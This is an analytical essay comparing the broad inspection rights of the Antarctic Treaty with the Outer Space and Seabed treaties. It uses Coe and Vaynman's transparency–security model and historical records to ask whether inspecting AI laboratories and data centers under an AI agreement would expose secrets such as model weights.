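# Why Inspection Was Cheap in Antarctica and Is Costly at AI Laboratories and Data Centers

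## What may inspectors do in Antarctica, on the Moon and on the seabed?

In an arms control inspection, representatives of one state examine a place under another state's control to check whether that state is keeping an agreement. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 grants an unusually broad right of inspection. States that do serious research on the continent may send observers to any station at any time, and the host may not turn them away. One explanation for this breadth is that Antarctica held few military or commercial secrets that observers could discover.

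If rival governments agreed to limit advanced artificial intelligence, they would need a way to check compliance, and inspecting AI laboratories and data centers is one candidate. Those sites are full of valuable information that an inspector could copy. If inspection worked in Antarctica only because there was little to learn there, it is a poor model for AI.

### What the Antarctic Treaty forbids

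Twelve governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959, and it came into force on 23 June 1961. Article I of the official text (United Nations, *The Antarctic Treaty*, 1959) reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and bans "any measures of a military nature", such as military bases, fortifications, maneuvers and weapons tests. Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. Both articles apply to everything south of 60 degrees south latitude, including ice shelves.

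The bans have exceptions that make an inspector's work harder. Article I allows soldiers and military equipment in Antarctica if they serve science or some other peaceful purpose. Article V does not ban nuclear power. William Muntean, a former American diplomat, points out in *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, which he wrote in 2024 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that a reactor may lawfully heat a station or drive a ship. An inspector who meets a sergeant at a station therefore has to find out what the sergeant is doing there to know whether the treaty has been violated.

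### Article VII, step by step

Only the treaty's Consultative Parties, the states with a seat at its regular consultative meetings, may name observers to carry out inspections. The twelve original signatories hold their seats permanently. A state that joins later has a seat only while it conducts "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, for instance by setting up a station or sending an expedition. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 58 parties to the treaty in December 2025, of which 29 were Consultative Parties. The other 29 must allow inspection of whatever they build in Antarctica but have no right to inspect others.

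An observer must be a national of the appointing state, which must give the observer's name to every other state with the right to inspect. The appointing state does not have to tell those states where or when the observer will go, or what it suspects.

Each observer then has "complete freedom of access at any time" to any or all areas of the continent. Observers may inspect all stations, installations and equipment, as well as ships and aircraft at the points where they load or unload cargo or people. They may therefore inspect a supply ship unloading at the ice edge but not one under way, and Article VI preserves every state's existing rights on the high seas south of 60 degrees. (Muntean's summary for CSIS lists ships and aircraft without the treaty's restriction to loading and unloading points.) States with the right to name observers may also observe any area from the air at any time.

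This is anytime access in the full sense, because the inspecting side may enter whenever it chooses and the other side may not refuse. Other clauses strengthen the right. Under Article VIII, observers answer only to the courts of their own country for what they do while carrying out their functions, so a host cannot prosecute them for how they inspect. Article IX made the right usable from the day the treaty came into force, with or without further rules on how to exercise it. Observers' reports go to all the states that take part in the consultative meetings, and no clause restricts what observers may write down or photograph. The provisions for enforcement are weaker. If a station commander refused entry, the parties would have to consult and look for a peaceful settlement, and the dispute could go to the International Court of Justice only if every party to it agreed.

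The last paragraph of Article VII requires each state to tell the others in advance about all its expeditions to and within Antarctica, including those that set out from its territory, all stations that its nationals occupy, and any military personnel or equipment that it intends to bring in for the permitted purposes. Inspectors can compare these declarations with what they find on the ground.

Muntean led an American inspection in early 2020, and his account for CSIS shows how the article works in practice. In December 2019 the United States sent the other parties the names of the team members and their agencies, but did not disclose the destinations. The team had chosen three stations on the Ross Sea: one South Korean, one Italian, and one that China was still building. It told the stations it was coming about 36 hours before it reached the first. The treaty did not require this notice,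 which was a customary courtesy to limit disruption and lower the risk of a transport emergency. The Americans did not tell New Zealand, which claims that part of the continent, that they were going. The inspectors had access to every part of each station. They found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. They found military personnel at the Italian and South Korean stations, but concluded that nobody had broken the rule on peaceful use.

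States still use their right to inspect rivals' stations. In January 2026 American officials made a surprise visit to Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills, the first American inspection since 2020, as Muntean reported in *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (2026). All 29 Consultative Parties sent representatives to the treaty meeting in Hiroshima that May, where the parties welcomed the inspection report, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Their welcome is notable because the report covered unannounced visits to Chinese and Russian bases, although communiqués tend to use polite language.

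The duty to announce has worked less well than the right to visit. According to CSIS, only 10 of the 29 Consultative Parties filed their annual report every year in the decade before the 2023 treaty meeting. China filed nothing from 2017 to 2022. Hardly any state reports its military personnel and equipment, although the treaty requires it. The Hiroshima meeting responded with a resolution urging governments to increase their efforts.

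### Visits on the Moon, observation on the seabed

Two later treaties placed similar bans on other remote places but gave inspectors fewer rights. The first was the Outer Space Treaty (1967). Its Article IV applies many of the Antarctic Treaty's rules to the Moon and other celestial bodies. States may use them only for peaceful purposes and may not set up military bases, test weapons or hold military maneuvers there, though they may use soldiers for research. The article also forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit.

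Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty requires a state with a base on the Moon or another celestial body to open it, along with any equipment and spacecraft there, to representatives of other parties "on a basis of reciprocity". Visitors must give reasonable advance notice so that the two sides can consult, take safety precautions and avoid disturbing normal operations. Any party able to get there may visit, whether or not it conducts research there. The article gives the host no explicit veto, but notice and consultations give it time to rearrange things, and a government could read "reciprocity" as permission to refuse a state that has refused others. That reading is untested because no state has a station on the Moon. The article applies only on celestial bodies, so it gives no right to inspect satellites in orbit, although the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons covers them.

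The *Seabed Treaty* (1971) bars states from placing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, or structures built to launch, store or test them, on the ocean floor. It applies beyond a coastal zone of twelve miles; inside that zone the coastal state itself is exempt. Checking under Article III proceeds in stages:

1. Any party may observe what other parties are doing on the seabed beyond the zone, provided it does not interfere with them.
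2. If reasonable doubts remain, the doubting state and the state responsible for the activity consult.
3. If the doubts persist, the doubting state notifies all the other parties, and the states concerned cooperate on whatever further procedures they can agree on. These may include inspection of the suspect object.
4. If a serious question still remains, a party may take it to the United Nations Security Council.

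Physical inspection thus comes third and requires agreement, except when inquiries fail to establish which state is responsible for an object. The inquiring state may then inspect the object, but must invite the states of the region to take part. A state that admits to owning a structure is better protected from inspection than one that cannot be traced, though it must also answer questions about the structure.

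The treaty's three depositary governments, the American, British and Soviet (now Russian), each hold a veto in the Security Council, which weakens the final stage. During the negotiations, smaller states doubted that they could check on violations themselves, according to a history of the treaty on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The text lets them ask another state for help.

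| Place | Notice | Right of entry | Right of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica (Antarctic Treaty, Article VII) | Observers' names in advance; none for the visit itself | Any area, station or equipment at any time; ships and aircraft where they load or unload | None |
| Moon and other celestial bodies (Outer Space Treaty, Article XII) | Reasonable advance notice, followed by consultations | Stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles, on a basis of reciprocity | None stated; reciprocity leaves the point open |
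| Seabed beyond twelve miles (Seabed Treaty, Article III) | None for observation | Observation only; inspection by agreement, or where nobody can identify the responsible state | Yes, though the doubting state may go to the Security Council |

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom joined all three treaties within twelve years, but agreed to access at any time only in the Antarctic Treaty. Remoteness alone cannot explain the difference, since the Moon is more remote than Antarctica.

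### What an inspection has to establish, and what it costs

An inspector compares what a state has declared with what is actually there, and looks for things the state has not declared. A single forbidden object can prove a violation, but compliance is much harder to prove, because a clean result covers only the places the inspector saw on the day of the visit. In Antarctica, inspectors may go anywhere, which reduces the chance that a state has hidden something elsewhere. They may also go at any time, which reduces the chance that the state removed forbidden items before they arrived. A clean report gives less assurance under a treaty that lacks either freedom.

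Even with full access, inspectors must use judgment, because the same radio mast or aircraft may serve scientists or an army. The Consultative Parties adopted *Antarctic Inspection Checklists* (1995) to guide inspectors, but said the checklists were optional and warned against using them as a questionnaire.

Antarctic inspections cost money, and distance and weather keep them rare. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia conducts treaty inspection of Antarctic stations* reports that 30 nations operate 76 stations, 40 of them year-round. A single Australian inspection program used Twin Otter aircraft, an air force C-17A Globemaster transport and the country's own ice runway. The treaty's secretariat had counted 60 inspections by early 2024, CSIS reports, or about one a year since 1961, though one inspection may cover many sites. Britain's eight inspections, for example, covered 138 sites.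 Some sites go decades without an inspection on the ground. The Program's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections* reports that when Australian inspectors landed at Molodezhnaya, once the largest Soviet station on the continent, they made the first ground inspection there since 1983. An Australian team had flown over it in 2010.

Inspectors also learn things about the host that have nothing to do with the treaty. On its trip to the Ross Sea, the 2020 team learned more about an Italian runway that could take American flights in bad weather at McMurdo, the main American station, and about South Korean preparations for a journey inland. Italy and South Korea seem to have lost little, if anything, by this. Article III of the treaty already commits the parties to share their scientific plans and make their results freely available, as far as is practicable, so hosts have already promised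 to disclose much of what an inspector might learn at a research station. Some inspections probably do reveal things a host would rather keep private. Muntean wants closer attention to telescopes and satellite ground equipment, which can have military uses, and a state might prefer that rivals not study those.

Antarctic inspection is cheap in the sense that it reveals little sensitive information. The money and travel it requires make it among the more awkward kinds of inspection to arrange. At military and industrial sites elsewhere, inspectors could learn enough sensitive information that states negotiated managed access, which lets the host cover up secrets unrelated to the treaty.

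### The AI counterparts

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, often hundreds of billions of them or more. They are stored as an ordinary computer file, so anyone who copies them and has suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training.

A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights. Chips process a very large amount of data and adjust these numbers a little at a time until the model performs well. Training the largest models takes thousands of chips weeks or months.

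An AI data center is a building or campus with thousands of specialized chips, on which developers train large models and run them for users. One site may hold several models, along with the data of customers unconnected to the activity an inspector came to check.

AI laboratories and data centers are easier to reach than Antarctica, the Moon or the seabed, but inspecting them puts more secrets at risk. An inspector can reach most data centers by road in an afternoon. But the evidence of what a training run did is stored on the same machines as the weights, the code and the data, so a visitor who can examine it freely may be able to copy them. Did governments open Antarctica to one another because there was so little to learn there? And can a rival inspect an AI laboratory or data center without taking its secrets?

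## Why does admitting inspectors cost a state anything?

A state that intends to keep an agreement still loses something by letting inspectors confirm it if the inspectors also see things that would help their own government in a war or an arms race. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) turned this observation into a formal theory of when rivals can agree to limit their weapons.

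Two rivals could save the money they would spend on an arms race by agreeing in advance to the settlement it would eventually give them, yet states rarely do so. Coe and Vaynman think the familiar explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state can remove that fear by letting the other side look. They argue that states often refuse because of a transparency–security trade-off, in which access wide enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to put the inspected state in danger.

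### The game

Two states, A and B, bargain over disputed goods worth 1 in each period. B may arm, and A may monitor B. Each period runs as follows:

1. A either offers B a share of the goods or takes a costly action that ends the bargaining, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
2. B chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends the game in conflict.
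3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ. A learns of a success at once, because B wants to use its new strength as leverage.
4. If the investment fails, A may still detect the attempt. The probability is τc when B is closed and A has only its own spies and satellites. It rises to τo when B is open and inspectors or declarations add to what A can see. A never receives a false alarm.

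If bargaining breaks down, each state receives a conflict value, W, which depends on B's condition at the time. "Armed" below means B's investment has succeeded.

- For A: W(A, open) ≥ W(A, closed) > W(A, armed)
- For B: W(B, armed) > W(B, closed) ≥ W(B, open)

The theory's central assumption is that opening B to inspectors can help A in a conflict and hurt B, but never the reverse. Inspectors may recruit informants, help to organize a coup or note targets for an air strike. Coe and Vaynman rule out the opposite effect because B would already have published any information that made it look stronger. They also leave out the financial cost of inspections, which they expect to be small compared with the cost of arming.

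Coe and Vaynman assume that arming is attractive enough for B to attempt it when there is no deal. B then stays closed and invests in arming, and A may respond with war or a build-up. In an online appendix, they show that B stays closed because openness would weaken it in a fight, and A would use that weakness to offer less or to attack. B is not trying to hide its arming, since A already expects it. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence that a state has something illegal to hide.

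### The floor and the ceiling

Under a deal, B does not arm and A gives it a larger share in return. If either side catches the other cheating, the deal ends. B has no reason to cheat in secret as long as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ[W(B, armed) − P] − k

Here δ is the weight each state puts on the next period, and S is the surplus the two states together save by avoiding arms and conflict. P is what B can expect after A has caught it, and τ is τc if B is closed or τo if B is open. The right-hand side is B's gain from cheating, less the cost. The left-hand side is the reward B puts at risk, weighted by the chance that A finds out. A finds out if the investment succeeds, or if it fails and A detects it. If λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.5, that chance is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.55. If τ rises to 0.9, the chance rises to 0.91.

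The floor, F, is the lowest τ that satisfies the condition. F is higher if B can build the weapon quickly or if the weapon would sharply change the balance of power. An agreement that holds a technically capable state to zero nuclear weapons therefore requires closer monitoring than one that allows it a hundred.

Under Corollary 1, a closed deal, meaning one without inspectors, is possible if and only if A's own intelligence is good enough (τc ≥ F). The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships and had no inspection clauses. They did not need any because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and newspapers could follow the work.

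Corollary 2 covers the case in which inspection reveals nothing useful beyond compliance (W(A, open) = W(A, closed) and W(B, open) = W(B, closed)). A deal is then always possible at some level of openness τo that is at least F and less than 1, however strongly B is tempted to cheat. Coe and Vaynman first suppose that B lets inspectors go anywhere, at any time and without notice, so that A is certain to detect cheating. If B cheats anyway, A responds exactly as it would have done without a deal, so signing has left A no worse off. As long as B complies, both states save the cost of arming. Because this leaves both strictly better off, a deal is also possible with somewhat less than perfect monitoring.

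Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty grants almost the same access as in that extreme case. Explaining Antarctic inspection by a lack of secrets in effect applies Corollary 2. But the corollary shows only that some deal is possible. It does not predict that states will choose anytime access, since any openness above the floor would be enough.

Corollary 3 covers the remaining case, in which A's own intelligence is too weak (τc < F) and inspection does reveal other useful things. An open deal then requires F ≤ C, where C is a ceiling on openness. C is the highest τo at which

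1 + δW(A, open) − k + δ[λW(B, armed) + (1 − λ)N] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

N is what B can expect with no deal. The right-hand side is everything the two states have to share over time. The left-hand side adds the current period's goods to what each state could get by walking out. A could attack or start a build-up while B is still open, and B could shut the inspectors out and start arming. If the left-hand side is larger than the right, no division of the goods will keep both states in the deal. Greater openness makes A's option more valuable, and when openness is above C, the left-hand side is too large. This problem arises because A cannot make a binding promise not to use what its inspectors learn.

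If a deal requires more openness than a state can accept, no deal is possible. In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman model two states, each of which can arm itself and inspect the other, and find that a severe trade-off between openness and security for either state is enough to prevent a deal.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A toy example with invented numbers shows how the floor and ceiling interact. Openness runs from 0 to 100, deterrence requires 60, and the inspected state tolerates up to 20 units of loss. Sites differ only in how much the state loses per point of openness.

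| Site | Loss per point | Loss at 60 | Highest tolerable openness | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty domain | 0.1 | 6 | 100 | Possible |
| Secret-rich site | 0.6 | 36 | 33 | None |
| Secret-rich site under managed access | 0.2 | 12 | 100 | Possible |

At the secret-rich site the state would stop at 33, far short of the 60 that deterrence requires. With these figures, a deal becomes possible once the loss per point falls to a third of a unit. More goodwill or longer negotiation over the number of visits would not close the gap.

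Managed access succeeds here on the optimistic assumption that covering unrelated secrets reduces the loss without making cheating harder to see. If the covers also hid some signs of cheating, deterrence might require 90 points of openness instead of 60. The loss would then be 18, and the state would only just accept inspection.

### What makes the trade-off severe

The difficulty depends partly on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman consider how many places inspectors must visit, how often and how closely. Inspection must be more intrusive if a weapon is small, if a state can make or deploy it quickly and at many sites, or if it looks like something civilian.

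The remaining risk is that inspectors will see other secrets kept at the site. Weapons factories, military bases and security service offices hold many of these, so each visit there risks exposing more. A government that hides a lot from its own citizens, such as corruption or discontent in the army, also has more to lose than one whose newspapers already report such things.

Coe and Vaynman compare two possible bans to show how these factors combine. The first forbids a state from producing the uranium or plutonium for a bomb. Inspectors would visit reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, which are typically few, large and slow. The second lets the state produce the material but forbids it from building a weapon. Building one is a small job that soldiers could do quickly at any of many bases and pass off as testing conventional explosives. Inspectors would therefore have to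 roam the bases, where the state keeps other secrets.

### Iraq in the 1990s

After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations special commission called UNSCOM sent inspectors to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs. Iraq had suspended the programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. The United States invaded in 2003 and found none.

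Coe and Vaynman argue that only very intrusive inspection could have reassured Washington about Iraq, but that Iraq could safely accept only limited inspection. Iraq had come close to a nuclear weapon before the Gulf War and still had the experts to try again. American intelligence alone could not have reliably detected a new attempt. Iraq had kept most of its biological weapons program hidden for years after the war, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

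Meanwhile the United States was secretly helping Saddam's opponents to overthrow him. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. Two kinds of site mattered most:

- Saddam's palaces were numerous and large enough to hide serious weapons work, so inspectors had to see them. He also lived in them, and a visit could show how his guards protected him.
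- The Special Security Office had the task of concealing the weapons programs, so inspectors had to visit its buildings and interview its staff. The same office ran Saddam's personal security.

Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to these kinds of sites. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. This is good evidence that fear of exposure shaped their behavior. Iraqi leaders may also have stopped cooperating because they had concluded that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions, but that does not explain why they obstructed visits to the palaces and the Office in particular.

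The model fits the case less well in assuming that both states know how much openness would harm B. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States was largely unaware of how much inspection threatened the Iraqi regime, and so misread its refusals. Their further claim, that there would have been no war without the trade-off, is harder to accept, because the United States was already trying to overthrow Saddam and might not have settled for his disarmament.

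### Commercial loss and secrets that stay stolen

Coe and Vaynman consider only the military advantage that inspection could give a rival. They say inspection poses few risks at a site that civilian firms own and run and that has no role in national security. Taken literally, that would make a privately owned data center in an open society fairly safe to inspect, even if it held a company's most valuable property.

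Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, partly fill the gap. They argue that when a technology is widespread in the civilian economy, inspectors can learn trade secrets about many products, and a rival can turn the economic gain into power. They studied 24 military technologies and found that agreements almost always failed when a technology was widely used and its military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, as with cyber weapons and drones. The one agreement in this group, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. The study covers far more cases than the 2019 article, which examined three arms races, but its results depend on how the researchers classified each technology.

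Commercial fears do not always determine whether a state accepts inspectors. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. Vaynman and Volpe report that the same officials also saw a benefit, because inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

The formal model could include commercial loss as a cost to B while the deal holds. A stolen design can reduce its owner's sales in peacetime, whereas military exposure does harm only if conflict follows. Let d be the value that inspection destroys in each period, which is B's commercial loss minus whatever A gains from it. The total that the two states can share under the deal then falls from 1/(1 − δ) to (1 − d)/(1 − δ). This lowers the ceiling, and it also raises the floor because a smaller surplus gives B less to lose by cheating.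 In the toy example, adding a commercial loss of 0.2 units per point to the managed-access figure would raise the loss at 60 points to 24 units, and the deal would fail again.

If A gained exactly what B lost, d would be zero, and A could in principle compensate B with a larger share of the disputed goods. But the compensation would go to B's government, not to the company that would bear the loss.

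Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how a running cost of this kind can end a deal. He models a pause in AI development between two powers, treating monitoring as a drain on resources and leaving out the security cost of transparency. The pause holds only while the monitoring that deters a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In his worked example, that condition is met for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out a pause from the start. These figures come from assumed payoffs, so they are weak evidence of how long a real pause would last, but they show that costs Coe and Vaynman set aside as usually minor can matter a great deal.

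Their model also assumes that expelling inspectors protects B more than it often does. In the model, A's advantage lasts only while B admits inspectors, and the conflict values return to their old level if B expels them. This is reasonable for the position of a guard post, which B can move, but wrong for a copied design or a file of model weights, which A keeps after the inspectors have gone. B loses such secrets at the first successful theft and cannot recover them by withdrawing from the deal.

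### Domestic politics

Other scholars have looked for the main obstacle inside governments. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are powerful only because of the trade-off. Each side refuses inspections strict enough to satisfy the other side's hawks, which gives those hawks a good reason to object.

The reply works only if some technical fact settles how much inspection is enough, and often none does. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Inspections served a purpose, because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. But both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, not findings from seismology. The talks failed to produce a complete ban,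 and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

Politicians may help set the minimum level of inspection, and opponents of a deal can raise it. Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears espionage restricts access, the restrictions leave doubt about its compliance, and opponents use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspection, which revives the fear of espionage.

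Politics can also change how much inspection a state believes it can safely allow. Soviet leaders accepted inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles partly because they had decided that their generals were protecting waste and incompetence more than military strength.

Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role in her later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which examines why states sign arms control agreements when they do and why some include far more monitoring than others. She counts about 225 such agreements since 1713. Her explanation is political volatility. A new leader, a changed cabinet or public unrest makes a rival less sure about the state it is dealing with.

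This uncertainty can lead to an agreement in two ways. States that trusted each other and relied on informal understandings may hedge by signing an agreement with light monitoring. If states had no agreement because they expected each other to cheat, they may now be willing to risk cooperating, but only with strict monitoring. This can happen even if the new leader is not a reformer. A government that was 90 percent sure its rival would cheat, and is now only 60 percent sure, may think a closely monitored deal is worth trying.

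The book keeps the idea that monitoring exposes vulnerabilities, but treats this as one drawback among several, and one that may stay the same while a government's beliefs about its rival change. The trade-off can then explain why inspection has serious drawbacks, and volatility can explain why a government decides to accept them at a particular moment. The two accounts still differ on trust, because in the 2019 article good enough monitoring makes the rival's intentions irrelevant, while in the book beliefs about those intentions help determine whether states sign at all.

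Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the ability to verify a deal matters only if both governments want one. He doubts that today's great powers do, and expects that a significant faction in Congress would oppose almost any agreement an American president reached. If he is right, a better inspection method would change little by itself.

### Three ways to ease the trade-off

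Coe and Vaynman name three things that should make deals easier. One is a trusted third party, which would have full access but report only whether the state was complying. This would remove the trade-off in principle, but both sides must trust the monitor. The inspecting state may suspect that the monitor would keep quiet about violations, and the inspected state may fear that a rival's spies have joined the monitor's staff, as CIA spies reportedly did at UNSCOM.

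Open societies should also find it easier to reach agreements with each other, because each can learn a good deal about the other without sending inspectors. The same benefit does not arise when only one side is open. During the Cold War the Soviet Union could learn much about the United States from public sources, so Washington pressed for inspections and Moscow resisted them.

The remaining remedy is better remote sensing, which raises τc. If τc reaches the floor, the states do not need inspectors. Coe and Vaynman point to a proposed missile freeze, which failed in 1964, and a similar negotiation, SALT I, which succeeded in 1972 after satellites had improved. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference mainly to changes in the missiles rather than to better satellites. By the early 1970s, they argue, Soviet military missiles stood in silos and no longer resembled the rockets that launched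 spacecraft, so American analysts could tell them apart. On that view, better remote sensing helps only if the forbidden activity looks different from the permitted one.

Better sensing and analysis can also increase how much an inspection reveals. Daley warns that even summary reports on the use of AI chips, combined with satellite images, power consumption and hiring records, could reveal a laboratory's schedule or how reliable a country's computing supply is. The inspected state also has to consider that a rival might store the data and learn more from it years later with better tools.

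## Did states accept Antarctic inspection because there was little to hide?

Coe and Vaynman's model makes it plausible that governments opened Antarctica to one another because observers would learn little there beyond whether the host was keeping the treaty, but it does not show that governments reasoned this way in 1959. If they did, any secrets they took to Antarctica should have made inspection awkward for them. They should also have refused similar access where they kept more secrets and granted it in other places that were just as empty.

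### What the negotiators wanted

In early 1958, as the United States considered whether to call a conference on Antarctica, its intelligence agencies estimated how Moscow would react. The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958) counted five Soviet bases, with a sixth on the way. Only the American effort was larger. It reported no evidence of Soviet military interest in Antarctica beyond the possible military value of data collected there. It considered it unlikely that the Soviet Union would test missiles, base submarines or aircraft, or set up part of a military communications network on the continent, but said that stations there might be useful for monitoring satellites on military missions.

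Washington therefore believed, almost two years before the treaty, that the Soviet stations concealed little of military importance. But the analysts based their forecast of Soviet behavior on other concerns. They expected Moscow to care about free access to the continent, equal status with the countries that had territorial claims, and the effect on other East–West negotiations. They also expected trouble over any clause that excluded the military.

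*Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (Musto 2019) attributes the American initiative partly to fear that the Soviet Union might soon deploy nuclear weapons in Antarctica. This fear is compatible with the intelligence estimate, since a government may guard against something it thinks unlikely. The Soviet presence was also growing, and the CIA's *Implications of Soviet Expansion in Antarctica to the US Position* (1958) reported plans for eight or nine stations.

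Musto also finds that the Eisenhower administration liked the continent's isolation, because terms agreed there would apparently "not influence [broader] disarmament negotiations, either favorably or unfavorably". The United States was the strongest nuclear power and did not want to accept rules in Antarctica that it might oppose elsewhere. American planners came closest to saying that Antarctica was easy to open when they argued that it would set no precedent, but they were not claiming that there was nothing to hide there.

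The Soviet government raised few objections to inspection. In April 1959, American and Soviet diplomats agreed that both sides might accept removing a limit on the number of observers. *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (Daniels, 1959) records a lunch between Paul Daniels, the State Department's special adviser on Antarctica, and the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov. Menshikov said he did not then foresee any major difficulties over inspection, and he showed no disagreement when Daniels suggested that soldiers might serve as inspectors. After two more meetings that week, Daniels concluded that the two governments still disagreed only about which countries could join the treaty later and how the parties would settle disputes.

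By October, inspection was a condition of American participation. The *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, sent to the delegation with its instructions, required "an effective right of inspection by the U.S. of all activities in Antarctica" and ranked this equally with peaceful use and the freeze on territorial claims. The delegation had more freedom to give way on regular meetings of the parties and compulsory settlement of disputes. The paper does not discuss what foreign observers might learn at American stations.

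The State Department's *Index* to its documents for 1958–1960 suggests that the conference itself spent little time on inspection. The index divides its entries on nuclear activities, territorial claims and later membership by country. Inspection has a single line of page numbers, and only one of those pages is among the fifty or so that cover the conference sessions. The evidence is crude, but it fits Daniels's account that the two main rivals had settled the matter in advance.

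States found it much harder to agree on nuclear explosions. Musto's earlier article, *Cold Calculations*, argues that no country opposed an atom-free Antarctica more than the United States, which wanted to keep the right to use nuclear explosions for scientific exploration. Countries in the southern hemisphere feared the effects on their populations and pressed the United States to accept a ban. Argentina's delegation did more than any other to obtain it.

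Antarctica has so few secrets partly because the treaty forbids the activities that would have brought them there. If the United States had kept the right to set off nuclear explosions in Antarctica, it could have brought nuclear devices, among its most secret objects, to a continent where Soviet observers could inspect any equipment. It would have had to keep the devices out, restrict inspection or accept a serious leak.

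Argentina and Chile also had territorial claims to protect. Both claims overlapped with Britain's, and CSIS describes a growing possibility of violence among the three before the treaty. It also reports that the seven claimant states insisted on the military and nuclear bans because they did not want anyone to threaten their homelands from land they claimed but could not administer. Inspection without its permission is an affront to a state that considers itself sovereign, even when there is little to see. The treaty eased this problem by leaving the legal status of every claim unchanged. Argentina and Chile have since made all their inspections in the areas they claim, which suggests that they value the right to inspect partly because it lets them monitor others on land they consider their own.

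No official in these records gives the lack of secrets as a reason to accept inspection. Officials may have thought it too obvious to write down, so its absence is only weak evidence against the explanation. Still, the explanation is an inference by later readers, and the reasons officials did record were different.

### The Senate debate

Opponents of the treaty had a chance to raise the danger of Soviet espionage at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on 14 June 1960. The hearing's published record, *Antarctic Treaty* (1960), focuses on American and Soviet intentions and claims. Several witnesses called the treaty a "giveaway" to the Soviet Union, according to a wire report, also titled *Antarctic Treaty*, in Papers Past, New Zealand's national newspaper archive. Some members of Congress wanted to delay ratification and formally claim part of the continent.

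Other critics worried that a government could use the clause allowing military personnel and equipment for science as cover for breaking the treaty. A New Zealand editorial of the same month, *Antarctic Treaty* (1960), replied that the United States had asked for this clause and that the Soviet Union had long resisted it. The committee approved the treaty unanimously a week after the hearing, according to another report in Papers Past.

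The best-known American justification for inspection comes from Herman Phleger, who had led the American delegation and told the committee during the ratification debate that Antarctica would provide practical experience of international inspection. CSIS takes this as the original American purpose, saying that Washington wanted to make it easier to reach later agreements with Moscow on nuclear testing, surprise attack and general disarmament. Musto's chronology is more convincing. In his longer article, *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* (2019), he finds that the United States first justified the project as an isolated one, and that the idea of a precedent became popular among officials during the negotiations. Phleger was also trying to persuade senators to approve a finished treaty, so his testimony is better evidence of what would appeal to them than of what his government had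 wanted in 1958.

Still, if American officials came to see Antarctica as a rehearsal, they had a reason to want very open inspection there regardless of how much the stations had to hide. A rehearsal is also easier to arrange where neither side risks much, so this motive and the lack of secrets can both help explain why states accepted inspection.

### Classified papers on the supply ships

Less than four months after the treaty took effect, the United States Navy found that it had something to hide. Its ships supplied American stations each year in Operation Deep Freeze, and observers could inspect the ships wherever they loaded or unloaded. The Navy had already taken steps to protect its codes. Ships likely to be inspected carried only cryptographic equipment and materials that a foreigner could see without compromising them, or whose exposure would do only harm that the Navy could undo.

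Other classified papers were still on board. On 13 October 1961 the Navy asked the State Department to interpret the treaty so that these papers could stay. A second message three days later concerned one of the supply ships, the USS *Arneb*. The ship had instructions to carry fewer cryptographic materials, but it also held other papers of every classification and would keep carrying them unless ordered otherwise.

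The request reached the State Department's special assistant for Antarctica. Owen (1961), in *Memorandum From the Special Assistant for Antarctica, Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, put the question to the deputy director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The Navy wanted observers to establish only that papers were papers. Owen drafted a position along those lines:

1. The treaty gives foreign observers no right to read books, documents or other papers. They may examine them only as far as they reasonably need to in order to confirm that they are papers.
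2. American personnel must stop observers from examining documents marked Secret or Confidential any further than that.
3. Stations and ships open to inspection must keep only the essential minimum of classified documents.

Owen asked whether the agency agreed and sent a copy to another official for comment. He called the question one of the first instances of "inspection law" developing.

It is unknown whether his superiors adopted the proposal. The State Department's *Index* to its documents for 1961–1963 lists only Owen's memorandum under "Classified materials issue", so that volume shows no sign of a decision. The memorandum is good evidence of what the Navy did with its codes and what it wanted for its papers, but it does not establish how the United States officially interpreted the treaty.

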